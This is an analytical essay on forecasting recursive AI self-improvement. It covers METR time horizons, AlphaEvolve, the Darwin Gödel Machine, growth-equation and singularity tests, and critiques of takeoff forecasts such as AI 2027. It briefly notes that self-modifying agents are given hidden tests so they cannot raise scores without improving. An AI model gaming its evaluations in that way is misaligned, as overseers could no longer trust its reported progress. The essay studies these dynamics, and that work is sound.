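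This also helps explain why two well-known records of AI progress have different shapes. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises linearly over time, while Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon grows exponentially. The two findings can agree because METR's statistical method assumes that the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length. If equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors, the ability index rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, just as a difference in chess ratings rises linearly with the logarithm of the odds of winning.

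### The limits of time horizons

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take almost any shape, provided that longer tasks were never easier on average. Difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

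A system whose ability rose steadily would pass through that flat stretch quickly, and its horizon would appear to accelerate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, but they see no reason for the relationship to stay close to a straight line for longer tasks. If METR added tasks that take people a month, it might find another flat stretch or a steep one.

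They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the horizons from METR's method, and were closer to them than the improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task an AI can do.

For the newest models, METR's tasks are also too short. After METR expanded its task set in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The last model it added to the page's chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026.

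The estimates were imprecise even before models reached that limit. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. As METR's tasks become too easy for the models, the choice of statistical method affects the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its method lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

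Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In METR's follow-up research, they were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even in software, doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the amount of automation, because an AI that fails less often may make more complicated mistakes that take people longer to fix. Modellers who use the horizon as A therefore still need to find out how much a longer horizon speeds up research.

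### Narrow and broad capability

Much of this difficulty comes from using one variable for both AI's ability to help produce better algorithms in the research loop and its ability to do other useful work. Cunningham and colleagues separate these into narrow capability, which speeds up AI research, and broad capability, which raises economic output.

Only narrow capability enters the condition for efficiency to accelerate. In the notation used earlier, this is a + bc > 1, where b is now the response of narrow capability to efficiency. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

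a + bc + s > 1

The extra term s describes how the benefit to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If s is −0.2, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the percentage increase in broad capability from a further 1 per cent gain by 0.2 per cent.

Suppose a + bc is 1.1 and s is −0.2. Efficiency and broad capability both start at 1 and initially grow at 100 per cent a year.

| Year | Efficiency | Its yearly growth rate | Broad capability | Its yearly growth rate |
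|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 111% | 2.6 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 200% | 43 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 billion | 1,000% | 141 | 10% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 148 | 0% |

Efficiency reaches a singularity after ten years, while the growth of broad capability slows from the start and capability never passes 148. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense of the term.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI does best where a computer can quickly check the result, as in making code run faster, and there may not be enough suitable training data for broad capability. They expect narrow progress to extend to mathematics, games and parts of chemistry, so it could still change a good deal outside AI research. A narrow acceleration could also become broad. For example, an AI trying only to improve benchmark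 scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, which would help in almost any kind of work.

Even within AI research, AI's capability may be too narrow to sustain recursive self-improvement. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that stage by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because efficiency accelerates for a while and then stalls on the stage that AI can't improve.

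To detect a narrow acceleration, researchers need a separate scale for narrow capability. The index in *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts Epoch's method to computer science research and development, could serve as one. If scores on such an index began to rise faster while the general index kept its old pace, that would suggest that narrow capability was accelerating without general capability.

### Why use one number anyway

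A model with ten kinds of capability would need a growth equation for each and estimates of how each affects the others. Researchers have trouble estimating even the few numbers that the simplest models require. One number is also a reasonable summary if the same systems tend to be best at everything, and so far they mostly have been. *Messier* (2026), which collects the results of AI agents on many benchmarks, fitted its own one-number scale and compared its ranking of 74 AI models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.85 when *Messier* used only programming tasks and 0.84 when it used only mathematics tasks.

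Errors in individual scores also matter less over a long period. According to METR's note, it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. A measure too rough to compare two new models can therefore still give a fair idea of the average rate of progress over several years.

Rankings show only which system is ahead, but a rate equation also requires the size of the gap. Two scales could rank every model identically, yet progress could be accelerating on one and not on the other, as can happen with Elo ratings and odds of winning in chess. The close agreement between domains also comes from a period when general and programming ability rose together. If automated research mainly improved narrow capabilities, a general index would average fast progress with slow progress, and could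 fail to show an acceleration in the abilities that drive self-improvement.

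## How much each self-modification adds

In a rate equation where A is computational efficiency, the formula fixes in advance how much each small rise in A speeds up the next. Real self-modifications vary widely in size. One might cut the cost of training a model by 1 per cent, while another has no measurable effect itself but makes three later improvements possible. AI systems have been improving parts of themselves since at least 2025, and some of the gains are on record. However, the systems that rewrite their own code are judged on benchmark scores, which are a different capability variable from A.

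### AlphaEvolve and the 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. People give it a starting program and an automatic way to score the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini language models suggest changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the versions that later rounds build on.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices in pieces, and Google uses it to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system has made training more efficient for the models it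 runs on, so this is a feedback loop, though a weak one.

Making the kernel 23 per cent faster shortened training by only about 1 per cent because the kernel is a small part of training. The speedup cut the kernel's own running time by 19 per cent, so the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time (between 3 and 8 per cent, since the 1 per cent is rounded). Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent.

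If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate used earlier, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days. AlphaEvolve's kernel therefore added about as much as three days of ordinary progress, and doubling efficiency would take about 70 gains of that size.

AlphaEvolve's other gains for Google's computing were also modest or local. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a kernel central to most language models, by 32 per cent, and the code just before and after it by 15 per cent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models moderate, and say the feedback loop takes months.

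The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Tuning such a kernel used to take months by their account, or weeks according to the announcement, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. If the engineers spent the saved time on something larger, the total effect on Gemini could be well above 1 per cent, but neither account includes an estimate of this.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, which had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was 100 per cent at Klarna but 1 per cent at Google, probably because Google's training code was already much closer to its limits. The 2026 account doesn't update the figure for Gemini.

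### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gets larger gains from a smaller loop. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

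The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

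After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has problems in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The SWE-bench gain averages a little under 0.4 percentage points per round, but the actual changes in score were much less regular. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than the agents they came from. Agent 24 led to many later innovations. If the system had kept only changes that raised the score immediately, it would have discarded some of the best agent's ancestors.

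The gain from any one round is also hard to measure. Even the most promising agents attempted only 200 SWE-bench problems, which leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points, as much as the agents gained in nine average rounds. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 problems used to compare agents but only 30.7 per cent on the full set. The original agent scored 14 per cent on both, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. We would expect such a drop when the highest scorer is picked from many agents tested on a few problems, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

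Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good the later agents became. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. The comparison is some of the most direct evidence that such a feedback loop works, because it tests the same process with and without the feedback. It suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents, though it doesn't measure the growth exponent.

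The same changes were worth very different amounts when Zhang and colleagues tried them with other language models and on the other benchmark.

| Improved on | Tested on | Language model | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
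| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 24.5% |

The agent improved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent improved on Polyglot itself, but the latter gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. A modeller could reasonably estimate that these self-modifications add 4.5 points to A, or 40, depending on the test and the model.

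The agents could not retrain the language model or change the rule for choosing which of them to modify. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. When the run ended, the best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial agents.

### Do these loops level off?

Later systems address some of these problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive all its descendants are, so it is less likely to discard an agent like number 24 because of a poor first score. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

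AIDE², an agent for AI research, edited its own code in a loop for eight days and kept only the changes that passed hidden tests. Hiding the tests makes it harder for the agent to raise its score without improving. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the eight-day loop as an established result, but describes it as an open question whether such gains keep compounding beyond a limited set of benchmarks.

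Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic, finding that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their answers worse. A self-modification can also do lasting damage, because models trained on too much of their predecessors' output gradually lose the variety of the original data.

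They distinguish weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They put almost all current systems in the weak category and think no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. The comparison with a fixed original agent suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a little of the strong kind, but its model was frozen and its search rule was fixed, so one would expect its gains to run out eventually. An AI company that trains a better model every few months doesn't have the limit of a frozen model. The levelling off of small loops is therefore weak evidence that the company's larger loop will level off at the same point.

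### Ceilings and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons for the growth spurts mentioned earlier. One is that the maximum possible gain is small. A kernel that runs at 50 per cent of the speed the chip allows can get at most twice as fast. If that kernel takes up 5 per cent of training time, a perfect version would cut training time by 2.5 per cent.

We don't always know how much improvement is possible. AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices of 14 different sizes by 1.3 to 4.5 per cent. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it reduced the number from 49 to 48, the first improvement in 56 years. Such small gains after so much effort suggest that little is left to find, but nobody has proved it. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, mathematicians don't know the fewest multiplications possible.

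The other reason, as in the earlier example of two-stage training, is that the stage AI can't improve comes to dominate the cost. Call the efficiencies of the two stages A₁ and A₂. The compute each stage needs is one divided by its efficiency, and the two costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose training uses 100 units of compute, and AI can improve the stage that uses 99 of them. Overall efficiency starts at 1 and can never exceed 100, whatever the value of A₁, because the other stage always uses 1 unit.

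To see how fast it gets there, suppose that A₂ grows at a yearly rate of 0.5A, so that research on the second stage speeds up in proportion to overall efficiency. Substituting this into the sum of the costs gives

dA/dt = 0.5A^2 − 0.005A^3

This is the damped equation from the first section, but the damping term now comes from the 1 per cent of training that AI can't improve rather than from an assumption.

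| Cost of the stage AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency A | Yearly growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 450% |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1,250% |
| 0.11 | 1.11 | 90 | 450% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99 | 50% |

Growth accelerates until the two stages use equal resources, then slows just as sharply. A 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.99 per cent in the first row, 0.5 per cent in the middle row and 0.01 per cent in the last row.

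In this example, AI's research on its own stage never slows down, and by the last row A₂ is doubling every five days. Someone following a benchmark for that stage would report very rapid progress, even though the cost of training hardly changed.

In reality people would keep improving the other stage. If its efficiency tripled every year, overall efficiency would eventually triple every year too, and the spurt would leave only a large one-off gain. The acceleration could resume if AI learned to improve the other stage as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new architectures, because checking the results takes a lot of resources. A series of spurts might look much like a smooth curve if AI moves through the stages quickly, but the smooth curve will be badly wrong if AI gets stuck on one stage for several years.

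### Improvements that open others

Ceilings make gains smaller than a smooth equation predicts, but a discovery that leads to several others, like agent 24 or one of Yudkowsky's cascades, can make them larger. Such discoveries also make the average a poor predictor of a single run.

Suppose nine in ten improvements lead to no others and the tenth leads to eleven. On average, each improvement leads to 1.1 others, which is above the threshold for a self-sustaining process. But a loop that starts with one improvement has only about a 2 per cent chance of continuing indefinitely, because it will probably hit a dead end before it finds a productive improvement. If it starts with 50 improvements, the chance is about 62 per cent, and with 500 it is almost certain to continue.

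If each improvement instead led to exactly one more, the average would be lower, but the loop would never stop. A smooth equation therefore suits a large laboratory with hundreds of projects better than it suits a single agent that starts with one version of itself. The laboratory's projects also have to be fairly independent, because having 500 of them doesn't help much if they all depend on the same discovery.

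### How much faster is AI research?

Figures for AI's current effect on research range from a slowdown to an eightfold increase, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of them.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled study, early 2025 | AI reduced productivity | Work by experienced open-source developers |
| METR survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' own estimates |
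| Anthropic survey, published April 2026 | About 4 times | Its engineers' own estimates |
| Anthropic's records, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |

The controlled study gives the most reliable evidence of these about cause and effect, but it used tools from early 2025, and AI coding has improved a lot since then. The surveys are more recent, but they rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. The count of code doesn't depend on guesses, but it doesn't measure the code's value. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of the self-reported gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. That seems right, although the people and methods being compared differ as well as the dates.

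Results from tests of AI working alone are just as uneven. According to the laboratories' own documentation, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's, and another in which AI systems that attempted whole research projects showed weaknesses in judgement and execution.

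AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both worked on problems that can be scored automatically, where AI does best, so their gains are probably larger than the same systems could achieve in AI research in general.

### From more code to more capability

Suppose that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and that AI makes them eight times as fast at it. A job that took 100 hours now takes 65, so they are about 1.5 times as productive. If their work takes up only half of a project's duration and the rest is spent waiting for experiments, the project finishes about 1.2 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how making one activity eight times as fast could speed up research by only 20 per cent. For the same reason, a 23 per cent speedup in one kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

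Engineers may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If AI makes it easy to produce ten charts instead of one, the number of charts rises tenfold, but the extra nine are probably worth less than the first. An engineer who reports a fourfold gain may be counting a lot of this work.

In Jones's model, a one-off gain in research productivity raises the rate of progress only temporarily. Suppose research effort was already growing threefold a year and AI makes it 20 per cent more productive. Progress speeds up at first, but the laboratory also reaches the harder ideas sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to what it was. With returns to research of 1, the laboratory ends up about two months ahead of where it would have been. A fourfold gain in total research effort would put it about 15 months ahead. The faster pace lasts only if productivity keeps rising, so the calibration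 described earlier measures how much each new model adds (about 9 per cent per index point, against a threshold of 15) rather than how much AI helps in total.

The early gains may also be the easiest, as they were for METR's agents on NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues mention an "apple-picking" model of AI research that describes this pattern. A survey taken early on would capture the rapid gains but not show how soon they would run out.

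These calculations assume that AI replaces people's work but leaves the experiments unchanged. AI could also choose better experiments, and Claude Mythos Preview's earlier results on research decisions suggest that it sometimes does. If better choices let a laboratory learn as much from half the experiments, the waiting time in the example would also halve, and projects would finish about 1.7 times as fast instead of 1.2. A count of merged code would not capture this gain, and might even fall.

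## From uncertain inputs to uncertain dates

Modellers rarely know to within a factor of two how much AI speeds up research or how fast the returns diminish. Errors in these estimates shift the forecast dates of some events more than others, and they shift the date of a singularity about the most.

### Small errors in the exponent

The table shows how many years software efficiency, A, takes to reach various levels under the basic rate equation dA/dt = kA^p, with A starting at 1 and k set to 0.5 per year.

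| Growth exponent p | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 20 | 60 | never |
| 1 | 4.6 | 14 | 28 | never |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10 |

The predicted time to the singularity is 1/(k(p − 1)), so when p is near 1, the divisor is close to zero and a small error in p changes the date a lot. If the true value of p is 1.1, estimating it as 1.2 halves the predicted time, and estimating it as 1.0 removes the singularity. The date of a tenfold gain hardly changes, because the curves for different values of p have had little time to separate by then.

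Suppose a forecaster's estimate of p follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then there is about a one in six chance that no singularity ever comes. The median date is 20 years away, but the average is infinite even if we leave out the cases with no singularity, because values of p just above 1 put it so far in the future. The same forecaster can still make a usable forecast of the thousandfold gain, which has about a two in three chance of arriving between 7.5 and 14 years from now.

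Forecasters therefore do better to predict when AI will reach a given level than when a curve will become infinite. But the predicted dates are still imprecise, because real estimates of p are much less certain than ±0.1. Tadepalli's range for r, the returns to software research, was 0.45 to 2.52. If β is 0.5, p is between about 0.73 and 1.76, and the thousandfold gain takes 41 years at the low end of that range and 2.6 years at the high end.

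The constant k gets less attention than p, but doubling it halves every time in the table. With p at 1.1, doubling k cuts the time to a thousandfold gain from ten years to five. Raising p to about 1.37 and leaving k unchanged would have the same effect.

### The integral test

A power law is only one possible shape. In general dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that gives the speed of growth at each level. Ord uses a standard test for whether such an equation has a singularity. Climbing from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

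t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time t* if the sum is finite, and never does otherwise. The test requires f to be above zero at every level, because growth would otherwise stop partway.

If f(A) = 0.5A^2, the integral is 2, which matches the two years we found in the first section. If f(A) = 0.5A, each doubling takes 1.39 years at any value of A, so the integral is infinite.

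In the closest cases, no measurement could settle whether growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that f(A) = A log(A) log(log(A)) just fails to produce one, while raising its last factor to any power above 1 does produce one. If that power is 1.001, the two speeds differ by only about 0.1 per cent when A reaches a trillion.

Reality may well be far from such a borderline. The larger problem is that the integral runs over all levels of A, but we can only measure the levels that AI has already reached. Suppose researchers follow A for twenty years, while it grows a thousandfold, and find an exponent of exactly 0.9. They would reasonably report diminishing returns and no sign of an explosion. If the exponent then changes to 1.2, perhaps because AI has learned to do some of the research that people used to do, A goes to infinity about twenty years later. Suppose instead that they measure 1.1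 for ten years and predict a singularity in another ten. If the exponent then falls to 0.9, the singularity never comes, and the next thousandfold gain takes ten years instead of five.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of f, because faster growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others. He would still count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. The elasticity is the percentage by which growth speeds up when A rises by 1 per cent, which in the power law is p. He would also want to know whether it is rising or falling, and how far and how quickly the generation time can shrink.

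He adds that small random departures from a smooth f usually don't change whether there is a singularity, provided growth never stops entirely. Larger departures can change the date a great deal. For example, if f(A) = 0.5A^2 and an obstacle slows research a hundredfold between A = 10 and A = 20, A takes ten years to cross that stretch instead of five weeks, and the singularity moves from year 2 to about year 12. Even perfect measurements of growth up to A = 9 would have given no sign of the delay.

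### Testing for an explosion

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) are much more hopeful about measurement. They propose that laboratories and regulators record benchmark results, power use and data traffic, and use these records to test whether AI is heading for a singularity. The central step is to estimate the elasticity over a moving window of time, by plotting the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope. If the slope is above 1 by more than chance would explain, they count this as evidence for runaway growth.

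They also give a formula for how many independent measurements this takes:

m ≈ 6.2σ²/(δ²τ²)

Here δ is the amount by which the true elasticity exceeds 1, σ is the size of the random error in the logarithm of speed, and τ is the spread of the logarithm of capability within the window. The factor 6.2 applies to a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects a real case 80 per cent of the time.

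Suppose the true elasticity is 1.1, the measured speeds are off by about 30 per cent, and capability triples during the window. The formula then gives about 550 as the number of measurements needed. Taking them more often may not help, because each speed then comes from a smaller change in capability, so the same error in capability distorts it more. A wider range does help, and 14 measurements are enough if capability grows a thousandfold during the window. But with p at 1.1 and k at 0.5, the thousandfold gain comes halfway to the singularity, so a test that becomes reliable only then gives a rather late warning.

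A positive result wouldn't give a date either. Suppose the estimate is 1.1 and the lowest plausible value is 1.01. With k at 0.5, the singularity would be 20 years away at 1.1 and 200 years away at 1.01.

The rule for a negative result is harder to defend. Jafari and colleagues write that failing to find an elasticity above 1, together with a suitable physical limit, certifies that there will be no singularity. But an estimate of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.3 also fails to show that the elasticity is above 1, so a laboratory with poor data would find this part of the test easier to pass than one with good data. A regulator should prefer the stricter rule given elsewhere in the same paper, which requires the upper end of the plausible range to be no higher than 1.

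The physical limit is the more interesting half of the proposal. Jafari and colleagues start from the electricity, cooling and bandwidth that a facility has, which put a ceiling on how much information it can process per second. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, for example, so a fixed power supply allows only so many erasures. They then prove that if growth is never faster than

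dA/dt = Φ(A)φ(t)

where φ is the ceiling set by the facility and stays finite, there can be no singularity as long as the integral of 1/Φ is infinite. The function Φ describes how much more capability a better AI gets out of the same amount of processing.

The theorem does not settle the hard question of what form Φ takes. If Φ is A^1.1, the model predicts a singularity even for a facility with a strictly capped power supply, because better software keeps increasing what each unit of processing achieves. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating Φ from past data, but those data cover only the levels that AI has already reached, so Ord's difficulty applies here too.

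The test result also depends on where zero is on the capability scale, although the paper treats the elasticity as unaffected by the choice of scale. Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero on a reference date. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows exponentially, so its elasticity is 1. If we record A − 1 instead, so that the scale starts at zero, the measured elasticity is 0.5 when A has doubled and 0.9 when A has grown tenfold. The measured elasticity rises towards the threshold even though A's growth hasn't changed.

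A modest version of the proposal would still be useful. Laboratories could publish the slope, its error and the range of capability it covers, without claiming to certify anything about levels they have not reached.

### One model and its dates

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) presents a small forecasting model that shows how the inputs affect the predicted date. The model uses processor performance as a rough stand-in for the intelligence of AI, A, which starts at 1 in 2019 and doubles every 18 months as long as people do the engineering. When A equals human intelligence, I, AI takes over the engineering and A grows according to dA/dt = kA^2.

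Kendiukhov set I at 100 because a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computing power was 10^19 operations per second, and the best supercomputers of the time reached about 10^17. With that value, the model predicts that AI will take ten years to catch up and another 2.2 years to reach infinity, which puts the singularity around 2031.

He points out that a tenfold error in I moves the date by less than five years, because A grows exponentially. He sees this as a strength of the model, and for moderate errors it is. But he cites estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. The highest estimate moves the singularity to about 2061. With the lowest, computers overtook the brain around 2001 and the singularity should have happened by 2004, which we can rule out.

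The exponent can move the date just as far. If growth after the takeover follows A^1.5 instead of A^2, and starts at the same speed, the last stage takes 4.3 years. With A^1.1 it takes 22 years, so the singularity comes in about 2051. If the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the AI's intelligence, there is no singularity. Kendiukhov notes that we can't tell from the growth observed so far which of these is right, because people have been doing the engineering and every version fits the record. We might learn something in the years just before the takeover, if AI begins to speed up the work gradually.

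He also added random fluctuations that grow with A. Without them, A reaches infinity after 20 periods if it starts at 1 and k is 0.05 (Kendiukhov gives 25). With them, simulated explosions came after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and some runs had none within the 200 periods he simulated. Strong fluctuations could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

Under fluctuations of this kind, A provably never becomes infinite, because the fluctuations push 1/A away from zero whenever it comes close. The explosions in the simulations must therefore be very large temporary spikes or artifacts of the simulations' finite time steps. The fluctuations also let capability collapse after a spike, which seems implausible for software that people can copy and store. The model of Li and colleagues uses random waits between improvements, which seem closer to how research works, and in that model the average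 date moved much less.

Kendiukhov regards 12 years as a lower bound. The gap between AI and people is probably wider than a comparison of computing power suggests, and the feedback may be weaker than he assumed. He thinks it is easier to say when a singularity is not yet possible than when it will happen.

### How long a takeoff might last

The larger forecasts mostly avoid infinity and estimate how long AI would take to get from one milestone to another. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the time between AI being readily able to do 20 per cent of the cognitive work in the economy and being able to do all of it. Davidson treats this as a distance to cover at a changing speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it takes to train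 the more capable AI. The speed depends on spending, better chips and software, and how much AI itself adds to the research.

He tentatively put the odds at about 25 per cent that this would take less than a year, 50 per cent less than three years and 80 per cent less than ten. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap takes two years to cross and a millionfold gap takes six. Nobody has trained an AI at the far end of the gap, so estimates of its size rely on indirect evidence, such as how ability varies with brain size.

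Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, when AI can do all the research on AI software. They ran many simulations, drawing the main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
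| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times |

In about 60 per cent of the simulations, AI made more than three years' worth of progress in under a year. In about 20 per cent, it made more than ten years' worth.

The 20 per cent figure depends a good deal on how much software can improve. Suppose a year of ordinary progress brings roughly a tenfold gain. If software can improve only a millionfold, only six years' worth of progress is available, and no amount of feedback can compress ten years of progress into one. If the limits are spread evenly between 6 and 16 factors of ten, two fifths of the simulations cannot produce ten years of progress in one, whatever their other inputs.

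One author, answering a reader's comment, said he had based that range on interviews about how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. He called the estimates especially speculative and agreed it was fair to say that the range should be much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should presumably also include nearer limits, which would make some explosions smaller.

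The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* uses a simpler method. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published this scenario of the coming years in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to complete each stage without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. The table uses their central guesses, and its last column assumes that the speed-up rises smoothly during each stage.

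| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

That is 118 years of human research in about ten months. If every speed-up is half as large, the total doubles to 21 months, which is still very fast. But if something such as a minimum time for each training run caps the speed-up at 25, the takeoff lasts five years. Nearly all of the difference comes from speed-ups far beyond the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

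### When it might begin

The *AI 2027* team forecast the start of the takeoff separately. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later, but nearly all of them still considered the scenario's date one of the most likely years.

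The most likely year in such a forecast can be much earlier than the median, because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities follow a lognormal curve, a typical skewed shape, with a peak two years from now and a median of four years. The event then has only about a 20 per cent chance of happening by its most likely date. Readers who took 2027 as a confident prediction misunderstood the forecast, though its title made that mistake easy.

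One of the team's timeline models extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better and much faster than a company's best engineers. The team gave substantial weight to a super-exponential version, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*, much of which is about this curve.

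The objection is easy to check. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. Starting from 15 minutes, it reaches a month of full-time work after 28 months. If the starting horizon were really only 15 seconds, it would still get there after 36 months. On an ordinary exponential, the same error would delay that date by 27 months instead of 8. The date therefore depends very little on the horizon that METR had measured and mainly on the 10 per cent reduction, for which titotal found little justification.

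He also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that the simulations made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. The simulations varied the numbers that went into each curve, so the results had a wide spread, but that spread didn't include any error from the choice of curves.

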